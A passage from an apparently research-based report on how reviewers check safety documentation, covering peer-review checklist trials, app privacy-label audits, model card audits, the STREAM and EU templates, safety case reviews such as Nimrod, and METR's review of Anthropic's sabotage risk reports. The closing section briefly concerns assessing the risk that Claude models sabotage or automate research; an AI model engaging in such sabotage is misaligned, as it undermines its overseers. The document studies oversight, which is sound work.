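| Speich and colleagues, plans | Email about ten items | 178 | Share of the ten items adequately reported | +0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

Emailing reviewers a list of reporting items achieved little. Speich and colleagues' confidence intervals make it unlikely that the email improved reporting by as much as one item in ten. In a 2007 study, adding a statistician to the review clearly helped, with or without a checklist. Checklists also added little in code review, compared with a simple instruction to look for security flaws.

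The 2011 result is harder to interpret. In the main analysis, the effect could have been zero, but 43% of papers with the extra review improved, compared with 20% of the others. Four papers in the ordinary group received the extra review by mistake. When the researchers grouped papers by the reviews they actually received, the effect rose to 0.33 (0.03 to 0.63), although this comparison is not fully randomised. The trial also can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the statistician who used it.

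*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined the two *Medicina Clínica* trials and estimated the effect of a checklist at 0.19 standard deviations (−0.22 to 0.61). Speich and colleagues are more optimistic about having experts persistently check papers against a guideline, and write that two trials found a strong improvement. But one of these is the 2011 trial, whose main result was uncertain, and the other, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomised only 24 manuscripts.

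Reviewers may have ignored the email because they were busy and unpaid, or they may have raised the right points and authors ignored them. In the 2011 trial, authors followed the checklist-based suggestions less fully than those from ordinary reviews. Authors also cannot fix some gaps at that stage, such as a missing explanation of the sample size calculation when nobody did one.

Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tried helping authors while they were writing, with a template that contained the checklist items. Authors with the template fully reported 57% of the items, compared with 50% for those given only general advice and a recommended guideline. The 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 4.6 percentage points worse to 18.4 better, because only 37 of the 130 authors sent back a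 manuscript.

### Better reporting and the detection of misreporting

These trials measured how well papers described the research. Cobo and colleagues say that their 2011 scale rates the report, not the research. A paper that fully described a badly designed study could score highly, so the trials do not show whether checklists help reviewers detect false findings.

Two other studies are more relevant because they concern misreporting that reviewers can check. Before a medical trial starts, researchers are supposed to register its primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. If they later present a different outcome as the main one, they may have chosen it because it looked better. An AI developer would do something similar if it planned to report refusals in long conversations but published only the results for single requests.

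Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) gave reviewers at 13 medical journals a sheet showing each trial's originally registered outcome. The journals began using the sheets at different times, in random order. The primary outcome matched a clear entry registered before the trial began in 40 of 105 papers (38%) accepted before the change and 27 of 68 (40%) accepted afterwards. The study's statistical model estimated the effect at −6 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −27 to 15, so there was no sign of a benefit, but a moderate one remains possible.

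Reviewers may have noticed the discrepancies. *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials* counted a trial as consistent only if it was registered before the first patient enrolled. Reviewers could notice a late registration, but the authors could no longer correct it. Editors may also have accepted papers despite a reviewer's objections.

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial. Each completed a short online course and assessed one paper with COBPeer, an online tool that breaks eight parts of the CONSORT checklist into detailed questions and asks the reviewer to compare the paper's primary outcome with the registered one. Pairs of experts supplied the correct answers, and the study compared the junior researchers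 with the journals' original reviewers of the same papers. The last column is calculated from the study's figures.

| Problem | Reviewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting | Journals' reviewers | 20% | 23% | −0.10 |
| Incomplete reporting | Beginners with COBPeer | 86% | 39% | 1.34 |
| Switched primary outcome | Journals' reviewers | 11% | 2% | 0.76 |
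| Switched primary outcome | Beginners with COBPeer | 61% | 23% | 1.02 |

The beginners caught far more of the incomplete reporting than the journals' reviewers did. The reviewers criticized adequately reported items about as often as incomplete ones, so their comments identified incomplete reporting no better than chance.

For switched outcomes, most of the rise in the hit rate from 11% to 61% could come from a greater readiness to object rather than greater sensitivity. If the journals' reviewers had kept their sensitivity of 0.76 but flagged enough papers to reach the beginners' false-alarm rate of 23%, they would have caught about 50% of the switches. Only 36 of the papers had switched outcomes, so the remaining difference may be due to chance.

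The comparison also favours the beginners because they had only one task, were trained for it and were asked about every item. The journals' reviewers had to assess the whole paper, and a reviewer who did not mention a gap may have noticed it and thought it unimportant. The researchers did not randomly assign people to use the tool, so they could not separate its effect from the effects of the training and the narrower task.

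COBPeer worked best on simple facts. When checking whether authors had properly reported the trial's registration, beginners caught 89% of incomplete entries and raised false alarms on 5% of adequate ones. For harms to patients, they flagged 97% of inadequate accounts but also 92% of adequate ones. The tool marks an item as incomplete if any detail is missing, whereas the experts objected only to gaps that would hinder someone combining the results of several trials. A safety template with very detailed questions could likewise make serious omissions hard to find among trivial ones.

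Much of this applies to AI documentation, where authors also describe their own work and want it accepted, and expert reviewers have limited time to question it. But a journal can refuse to publish a paper until the authors answer reviewers' questions, and outside reviewers of a system card usually lack that power. Reviewers could check for switched outcomes only because the researchers had registered a plan. A similar check on the refusal test would require the developer to publish the test set's scope and the main measure before running the test.

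### Privacy labels in app stores

App-store privacy labels are closer to model cards, because companies use them to describe their own products to the public. Each label lists, in a standard format, the personal data an app collects and why. Apple introduced labels in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. According to *Disclosure Divergence* (2026), most users of Google's store see the label first and read the full privacy policy only if they have concerns. A falsely reassuring label may therefore keep them from reading the policy.

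Apple says it has not verified the labels, but outsiders can check them by recording what an app sends over the internet. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this for 5,102 iPhone apps. Its software tapped through each app for three minutes, recorded the data the app sent, and inferred the purpose from clues such as the recipient's address. It then compared the results with the label.

The labels of 3,423 apps (67%) were wrong. Nearly all of these (3,281) left out data that the app collected. The stated purposes conflicted with the inferred ones in 1,628 apps and were incomplete in 677, and some apps had more than one kind of error. An omission on Apple's label is harder to spot than a blank field in a model card because the label lists only what an app collects, so a missing entry looks the same as data that the app does not collect.

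Xiao and colleagues selected apps that used functions giving access to sensitive data or had labels that disagreed with their privacy policies, so the 67% is not an estimate for the whole App Store. A three-minute test can also miss data that an app sends only occasionally, and a wrong guess about the data's purpose can make a correct label look false.

Many of the errors were probably honest mistakes. Developers often add ready-made code from other companies, for example to show advertisements or count users, and Apple requires them to declare what this code collects as well. They often don't know what it collects, and the other company's instructions may mislead them. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 guides from such companies on filling in the labels, and found that nine were incorrect, four were incomplete and one was vague. Code from the analytics company Flurry collected precise locations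 from 76 apps, but Flurry did not tell developers in its guide to declare location data.

More recent audits point the same way. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) examined apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset and found 1,127 cases of undeclared data, which made up 63.1% of all label violations. In the remaining violations, developers had stated that an app did not collect certain data when it did. These contradictions were much less common for data that developers collected themselves than for data collected by other companies' code, which suggests that developers usually understand their own practices. (The 63.1% is a share of violations, so it doesn't show how many apps had a wrong label.)

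*Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared the privacy policies, labels and network traffic of 2,611 Android apps in Spain. Mismatches between declared and observed practices were especially pronounced in apps from public bodies, and often involved technical data sent through outside companies' code and services. Public bodies have less commercial reason than companies to hide what they collect, so ignorance is a plausible explanation here too.

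Some developers declare more data collection than their apps carry out. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) examined 70 Android labels by hand and compared two apps' labels with their source code. It found that Signal's label declared too little and Instagram's too much. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023), a larger study of Google's labels, also found both errors, and excessive declarations were still common ten months after Google's deadline. Developers probably don't over-declare on purpose, because it puts customers off. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) describes research in which demand fell for apps that disclosed sensitive data on their labels. This loss of demand also gives developers a motive to declare too little.

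*Helping Code Reviewer Prioritize* (2023) checked 15 Android apps against their code and found that Omio, a travel app, sent national identity numbers off the device without declaring it. This omission is harder to excuse because a developer is less likely to overlook an identity number than technical data gathered by third-party code. Still, none of these audits could establish what a developer knew or intended.

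Indirect checks can exaggerate how often privacy labels are wrong. *Honesty is the Best Policy* describes an audit of 1,759 iPhone apps in which 80% of the apps whose labels declared no data collection contained at least one tracking library. But an app can contain such code without running it. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a comparison of over 100,000 apps available for both iPhone and Android, in which 60% had inconsistent labels across the two platforms. Apple and Google use different categories and definitions, so a developer could answer both sets of questions correctly and still appear inconsistent. *PrivPRISM* also cites research that found Google's abstract definitions made accurate reporting difficult.

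AI developers also fill in their own documents, often without outside verification, and must fit their answers to someone else's categories. A company that builds a product on another developer's model may repeat that developer's mistakes, as app developers did when they followed Flurry's guide. However, most readers of privacy labels are ordinary customers, and the audits did not test whether an expert could spot a false label by reading it. Apps are also easier to check, because anyone with the right equipment can record their traffic. Outsiders can send their own harmful requests to a public model, but this will not tell them whether the developer's log of 500 replies contains 496 refusals.

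## What published AI documentation contains

Most audits of AI documentation measure completeness by counting which topics developers have written about, because researchers rarely have a way to check whether the documentation is accurate. They can check an app's privacy label, for example, by recording what the app sends, but AI documentation seldom has a similar test.

### Empty sections on Hugging Face

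In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 models that developers had uploaded to Hugging Face by October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used software to search each card for keywords and decide which sections it contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
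|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained their models, but few described how well they worked or where they failed. Popular models had more complete cards, but 61 of the 100 most downloaded still had no limitations section. Over time, the share of cards with a training section rose, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections fell.

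Sections did not always contain what their titles indicated. Liang and colleagues used software that groups sentences by subject, and found that only 26.9% of evaluation sections discussed results. By that count, about 4% of all cards discussed evaluation results, although the software may have missed results in tables. Among the top 100 cards, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is "not intended for production". Such disclaimers may protect the developer, but they don't describe how the model fails, which a reviewer needs to know.

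Few cards covered environmental impact. In 542 of the 639 that did (85%), the section's text matched a template from a tool that builds models and writes part of the card. Liang and colleagues welcome this, which is reasonable because a tool can track the emissions from a training run. A tool can't fill in a limitations section in the same way, because someone first has to find out what the limitations are.

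The researchers also tested whether fuller cards affect how much people use a model. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team compared downloads of these models in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with downloads of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change. For 16 of the 42 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. For the other 26, which received their cards a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group.

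Chance explains the difference between the batches at least as well as the Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang and colleagues suggest may have hidden the effect in the larger batch. Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the comparison models too.

Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that the cards are accurate. People might download a model because its card explains how to run it, even if the card's safety claims are false. The cards in the trial averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to produce, which leaves little time for testing a model. A long card is therefore weak evidence that anyone has investigated the model closely.

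### Copied risk sections

Rao and colleagues found about 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face when they collected material for their RiskRAG tool in July 2024. Only 14% of them, about 64,000, discussed risks, and 96% of those had the same risk text as a card in an initial set of 2,672. Each original text therefore appeared on about 24 cards on average, and only about one in 170 of all the cards had original wording about risks.

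A presence check would pass all 64,000 because none of the sections is blank, and a word count would pass them too. Even a careful human reviewer could miss the copying, which is visible only when cards are compared. Software can compare every section with every other and flag matches, but a developer could evade this by having a language model reword the text.

Copying a limitations section from another model's documentation is sometimes legitimate. Many developers take an existing model and train it further on their own data, and the new model may well inherit the old one's biases. Liang and colleagues quote a limitations section with this warning for a model derived from BERT, an older language model. But further training can also introduce faults or weaken safeguards, which a copied section won't cover.

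Suppose the developer in the refusal example lets others adapt its model, and 23 of them keep the sentence "The model refused 496 of 500 harmful biology requests" on their own models' cards. The sentence is true of the original model, but nobody has tested the 23 adapted models. A reviewer could spot the problem if the template required each result to name the exact model version tested.

Smaller and more recent samples have similar gaps. Mehraj, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AI Model Cards*, read 90 cards for popular models on four websites in April 2025. Basic details of the model appeared in 85 cards, and the other five were essentially empty. Limitations appeared in 38 cards, risks in 13, and safety in 13.

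Model cards differed greatly between websites. Nvidia's generally covered privacy, safety, security and risk, while those on Kaggle, a site where many developers share models, mostly gave only model details and instructions for use. The contrast suggests that developers fill in safety fields more often when someone expects them to, though Nvidia may also find it easier to impose a house style on its own staff than a public website does on strangers.

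*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with a list of 43 ethical requirements drawn from guidelines and documentation templates. Earlier research had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face. All ten explained the quality of the model's data, training or results. Four of the praised cards and two of the others assessed the risks of using the model, but none described security measures against outside threats.

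### How Evaluation Cards scores test results

Some audits check what information comes with published test results. *Evaluation Cards*, by Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), describes a website that collects results and flags missing details. (It is separate from the similarly named EvalCards template.) In June 2026, the website had about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, standard tests that people run on many models.

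The site gives each benchmark a completeness score based on 28 fields:

completeness = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₈) ÷ 28

Each s is the score for one field. A simple field scores 1 if it has an entry and 0 if it is blank. A field with several parts scores the share of parts filled in, so two out of four would earn 0.5. A benchmark with 20 full fields, two half-filled ones and six blanks would score 21 ÷ 28, or 75%. Every field has the same weight, so stating the benchmark's score type counts as much as listing its known limitations.

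The median score was 10.7%, the equivalent of three fields out of 28. This probably reflects gaps in the database more than poor documentation by the people who create benchmarks. Many of the fields come from benchmark descriptions that a language model compiles from papers and websites, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. Since two thirds of all benchmarks had no description, the median was almost certain to be close to 11%. Many benchmarks without a description may have good documentation that the software had not processed.

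A separate check covers whether anyone could repeat a test. For most results it requires only two settings, the temperature (how random the model's replies are) and the maximum length of a reply. Tests of AI agents need three more details, including the limits on the test. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required detail. Even the remaining 3.5% might be hard to repeat exactly, because the check doesn't require the prompt, the random seed or the hardware.

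For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both developers and outside evaluators had reported results. On these pairs, developers filled an average of 0.0% of the basic fields and outside evaluators 16.6%. Comparing the same pairs is fairer than comparing all results. But the site imports many results from standard testing software, which can record settings automatically, and copies others from leaderboards. A developer who gave the temperature only in a system card could have scored zero because the import missed it.

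Disagreements between benchmark scores are hard to resolve when the test settings are missing. Three organisations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and their figures ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. One of them may have made a mistake, or they may have run the test differently, but readers cannot tell which without the settings. Of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 had scores that differed by more than 5% of the scale. Some of these differences could be chance, since two answers on a 30-question test are worth almost seven percentage points. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no second score to compare it with.

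Ghosh and colleagues warn that completeness measures "adequacy not rigor", so a score shows how well someone has documented a test, not how good the test is. They fear "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation. They avoid letter grades and pass marks for this reason, but admit that they cannot fully prevent the misreading. A percentage is easy to misread this way because most people have seen percentages used as marks.

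### Section names and weighted scores

Even when a model card covers a topic, the information can be hard to find because section names vary widely. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documentation for five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards, and found 947 different section names. Information about using a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight.

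This variety makes models harder to compare and audits less reliable. A keyword search for "limitations" could easily miss a section called "Things to watch out for".

Mamirov and colleagues found that over 90% of the 100 model cards they sampled covered evaluation metrics, whereas Liang and colleagues had earlier found evaluation sections in only 15.4% of cards. The studies differed in their samples, dates and definitions, so neither figure describes a typical model card. About 65% of the cards in Mamirov's sample mentioned safety evaluation, though often superficially.

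The researchers then built an automatic scorecard for 50 models. For each field, a program searches the web for documentation, and three language models label what it finds "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The majority label determines the score. The total cost was less than $3. Safety evaluation is worth 25 of the 100 points, and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, are worth 20.

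The researchers set these weights by their own judgement, and some are odd. Describing the model's architecture earns a developer four points, while reporting refusals, such as the 496 out of 500 in the earlier example, earns one, as does reporting red teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour).

The weights also affect which gaps look largest. Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 points for missing information on deception, 124 on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and 116 on child safety. Each of these fields is worth four points per model, or 200 in total, so developers lost 74%, 62% and 58% of the available points. These percentages would be a better guide to what is missing than the point totals, which depend on how much each field is worth. Red teaming is worth only one point per model, so developers could lose at most 50 points on it, and it could never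 rank among the largest gaps even if no developer reported any.

The overall scores are hard to interpret. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, but the paper does not state how many points a label of "mentioned" is worth or what happens if the three language models choose three different labels. The labels do not include "not applicable", so a vision model that cannot converse could lose points because its documentation does not mention sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Mamirov and colleagues also do not report comparing the labels with human judgements.

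They acknowledge that developers might write to maximise their scores, but argue that requiring detail makes this harder. This requirement stops a developer from earning full marks with a bare heading, but a language model can easily supply the detail.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

A template for one kind of test can contain more precise questions than a general model card. STREAM is a voluntary checklist for benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). Version 1 appeared in August 2025 and was still the latest in October. It has 28 items in six groups, though some of the items are alternatives for different kinds of test.

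| Group | Example of what the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which results would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability |
| Test and scoring | The number of questions and how graders marked the answers |
| Elicitation (how testers drew out the model's abilities) | Which safeguards were on during the test |
| Performance | The uncertainty of the score |
| Comparison | How well human experts did, and how their test differed |
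| Interpretation | What evidence would have disproved the conclusion |

Under the item on disproof, the developer also states whether it registered these conditions in advance. Registering them early could reduce the confirmation bias that Leveson criticises in safety cases, because a developer who has already named a dangerous score will find it harder to explain that score away. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

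McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM rates the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, although some of its items would help an expert spot a poor test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so their scores show where developers started rather than how well they followed the standard. For most tests, two of the three analysts graded the report separately, then settled disagreements with the third. The analysts also invited the companies to object. Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, still found some subjective judgement unavoidable.

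Eight of the 23 criteria were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly by any report. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation or the conditions that would disprove its conclusions. Developers could improve by copying each other's best practices, which no report came close to combining. For any one test, Gemini's report at least partly met no more than five of the 19 applicable criteria.

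Missing context can change what a reader concludes. On a virology test, o3 scored 59%, the same as the older model o1, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators ran a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report stated which version it had used, but the creators had not yet published their recommended method, so few readers could have known how the choice affected the comparison.

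The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests. They note under their chart that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. A reader who saw only the two scores would overestimate the model. The comparison field is useful only if it also includes how the tests differed, which STREAM requires.

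### The European Union's form

The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a standard documentation form, but much of the information in the form may never become public. The Decoder, a news site, lists the form's main topics as architecture, design, training methods, data sources and energy use. Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*, an online version for companies to fill in, begins with the developer's legal name, the model's identifier and evidence that the model is authentic.

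Crosses beside each item on the *Model Documentation Form* show whether it may go to the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model. Developers must give these companies the items marked for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only if the AI Office asks, and it must state the legal basis and purpose of its request. The form has no column for the public, so someone who audits published documents cannot tell how fully developers have completed it.

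Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are compulsory and took effect on 2 August 2025. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported that the AI Office could enforce these duties from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones. Legal enforcement gives developers a stronger reason to be accurate than a voluntary model card does, provided the AI Office asks for the forms and checks the answers.

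A high score in the *AI Transparency Atlas* does not show that a developer has met these duties. Mamirov and colleagues based its scoring fields partly on Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, whereas the form follows Annexes XI and XII, which cover general-purpose models.

### Why developers leave fields empty or copy them

Counting blank fields does not show why developers left them blank, and few researchers have asked them. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which Hugging Face users found limitations and intended uses the hardest sections to write, which fits their own counts. A developer already has the training settings on file, but to describe limitations, they must imagine how strangers will use the model and then test it. Rao and colleagues cite research in which even AI practitioners and researchers struggled to anticipate risks. A developer who has not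 done this work can finish the card most quickly by skipping the section or copying a plausible one.

Developers may also provide information that is easier to give than what the template calls for. Mehraj and colleagues found information on intended use in 69 of their 90 cards, but it was more about how to run the model than what to use it for. Only 15 cards described misuse.

Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that the original model card template is partly responsible, because it introduced ethical considerations vaguely and near the end. Researchers could test this by giving some developers the heading "Ethical considerations" and others a specific question, such as "What happened when users rephrased requests that the model had refused?" If they are right, the question should produce more original answers.

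Other explanations concern incentives. Mamirov and colleagues argue that documentation takes staff time, that it can reveal trade secrets, and that the necessary information is scattered across teams. McCaslin and colleagues add that developers often write reports under intense commercial pressure. These reasons are plausible, but neither group measured how much each one matters. Developers may also have good reasons to withhold test questions, since publishing them can help people misuse a model or let the answers leak into future training data.

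There is slightly more evidence about what readers want. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 people between February and April 2026 (their paper gives the number as ten in places). Most ran evaluations or worked on policy. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted enough information to repeat a test, while all the policy participants cared about who had reported the result. Policy participants also wanted clear conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical details. The site therefore offers a plain-language summary and a more detailed research view of the same data.

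Interviewees generally liked the site, and one said of the time it saved, "it's huge". This is weak evidence that it works, because the researchers built the site themselves and recruited interviewees through their own contacts. The researchers have not yet done a systematic usability study. The interviews are also little help in explaining empty fields on Hugging Face, since the researchers mostly asked about reading and running evaluations rather than writing model cards.

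Readers also have to work out what an empty field means. Dhar and colleagues filled in their EvalCards template for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, using what they could find in public reports. They listed 11 capability results, six of them without a named metric, and entered "N.A" in every field for safety tests and outside risk assessments. The developer might have run no safety tests, run some without publishing the results, or considered them irrelevant to the model. A reviewer would respond differently in each case. A template could make developers choose between "not tested", "tested but not published" and "not applicable". This would take developers a few seconds and help the reviewer decide what to ask next.

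## Case reports: how reviewers examined real safety claims

A case report describes real people reviewing a real safety argument, with the deadlines, long documents and commercial interests that experiments usually leave out. It can show how a reviewer missed a mistake, but not whether the same reviewer would have caught it in another format. It also can't show how often reviewers miss mistakes, since people tend to write up the cases that went unusually badly or well. Habli and colleagues describe published accounts of successful projects with safety cases as little more than "detailed anecdotes", which are hard to compare because the systems and reporting styles vary so much.

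### Two reviewers and one diagram

The 45 fallacies that Graydon re-examined, none of them strictly formal, came from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues. Two of the researchers independently read three industrial safety cases and marked any reasoning they thought faulty. They then met to agree on which comments described real fallacies.

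One of the cases argued that aircraft over Europe could safely fly with less vertical distance between them. The reviewers read its nine pages of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Reviewer A found 15 fallacies and Reviewer B found 18. They had only 4 in common, so together they found 29 different ones.

A small overlap suggests that both reviewers missed a lot. Ecologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the share of marked fish in a second catch. Reviewer B found 4 of Reviewer A's 15 fallacies, or about 27%. If Reviewer B also found 27% of all the fallacies in the document, the total would be:

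15 × 18 ÷ 4 = 67.5, or about 68

By this estimate, 39 fallacies escaped both reviewers. But the method assumes that the reviewers worked independently, that every fallacy was equally easy to find, and that both marked everything they found. Reviewer A did not. The argument used one faulty inference again and again, and Reviewer A marked the first few instances and ignored the rest, while Reviewer B marked them all. The published counts imply that this inference appeared 15 times and that it accounts for all four shared finds. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how one counts the repeats:

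| Treatment of the repeated inference | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the reviewers marked it | 15 | 18 | 4 | 68 |
| As if Reviewer A had marked every repeat | 26 | 18 | 15 | 31 |
| As a single flaw | 12 | 4 | 1 | 48 |
| Left out | 11 | 3 | 0 | Cannot be calculated |

The last row is the most informative. Apart from the repeated inference, the reviewers found 14 fallacies between them and did not agree on any. Both marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, but they chose different passages. Reviewer B found only 3 of the 14 fallacies, and both reviewers may have missed others. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that Reviewer A found a wider variety of fallacies because of a stronger background in logic. With only two reviewers this is a guess, but in a small study, differences between reviewers could easily hide the effect of a format.

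The repeats also affect which errors appear most common. "Using the wrong reasons" was the largest group in Graydon's breakdown, with 16 cases, but 15 of them were this one inference. If that inference is counted once, the largest group is fallacious use of language, with ten cases. This slightly favors templates, because they can require definitions.

One argument in the diagram looked well supported but was not. The claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew's training was valid. Only one of the four premises beneath it concerned validity. The other three were that parts of the training programme had been specified, which could also be true of a bad programme. A reviewer looking for goals with nothing beneath them would have accepted this argument.

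The other two documents gave very different results. In two pages of GSN about the safety of European airspace as a whole, the reviewers found 14 fallacies, four of which were found by both. Both objected that the argument treated each region separately and left out the handover of aircraft between controllers in different regions. In 22 pages of bulleted prose about storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, Reviewer B found no fallacies. Reviewer A found three, but the reviewers later agreed that one of these was sound reasoning. In one passage, the writers said they had treated uncertainties conservatively but gave no evidence of it.

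These reviews don't establish that prose leads to better arguments than GSN. The two airspace cases were preliminary, the subjects were different, and the reviewers considered the waste case the most compelling of the three. Flaws may also be harder to notice in prose, so a low count could mean a poor review. A fairer comparison was possible because the case on vertical distance also existed as an ordinary document, with the GSN version in an appendix. The researchers read only the GSN to keep the work manageable. Having other reviewers read the same argument in prose could have provided some evidence about the effect of format.

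The researchers had no list of the true flaws and checked their findings only against each other's, so the study has no hit rate or false-alarm rate. They were also testing their own hypothesis that fallacies are common in safety arguments, which may have made them more inclined to find some.

They used the results to draw up a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for. The list includes "pseudo-precision" but not "style over substance", because they classed the latter as an emotional appeal and assumed that safety arguments contain none. A reviewer who relied on the list would therefore get no warning about a weak argument that is well presented.

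### Open hazards in the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review of 2009, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaked fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft already had a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

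The safety case numbered and labelled its hazards. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's finding that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the duct that included the hot pipe, had both labels, and BAE Systems had not assessed it properly. Because the two groups overlapped, between 40% and just under 70% of the hazards had at least one of these labels.

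The labels accurately recorded unfinished work, as the format's supporters would hope, and anyone who counted them would have seen that the safety case was far from complete. The failure came at the handover meetings in 2004, when BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says that the Ministry accepted the work with little review or challenge, and quotes the inquiry's regret that neither the Ministry nor QinetiQ asked "some intelligent questions".

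A useful rule would have barred anyone from signing off the safety case while any potentially catastrophic hazard was still marked "Open" or "Unclassified". A completeness score would not have helped if it counted those entries as filled fields.

The inquiry also found errors of fact, analysis and risk categorisation throughout the work. A reviewer would have had to examine the aircraft or the analysis behind each entry to find these errors, because the labels could not reveal them.

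According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the inquiry proposed that safety cases should instead be succinct, easy to understand and light on documents, among other things. This is sensible, since open hazards are easier to notice in a short list. But a misleading meeting could have had the same result however long the document was. Inexperience may also have played a part, because the British military had introduced its safety case regime only in 2002.

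The people who signed the safety case had to pick out the hazard that mattered from many others, while the inquiry knew from the start which one it was. The design flaws had also existed for decades without causing an accident. This example shows that people can accept a safety case even when its labels mark it as unfinished. To learn whether open hazards predict accidents, researchers would also need the safety cases of aircraft that flew for years without an accident.

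### A survey of 16 employees

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest equivalent in AI, and the reviewers have usually seen much more than the published document. For its review of a pilot report on sabotage by Claude models, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

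The most detailed published account concerns Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which one section argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Unlike the August report, which numbered its claims on misalignment, this section did not mark its main claims. It had a few general headings, such as "Threat model" and "Our risk mitigations", and a table summarising the evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) therefore had to pick out five claims, in effect adding an annotation scheme, before it could assess the argument. It rated the claims for the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed.

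The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model had already outgrown most of the company's automated tests. They had to judge whether, with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it met the threshold. METR found several problems with the argument and the survey, and did not find them all in the same place:

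| Problem | Where METR could see it |
|---|---|
| The argument overlooks AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. | The risk report |
| The report treats AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing for this. | The risk report |
| Five employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". | The model's public system card |
| The lowest answer that employees could choose was "<50% chance". | The survey questions, which Anthropic shared privately |
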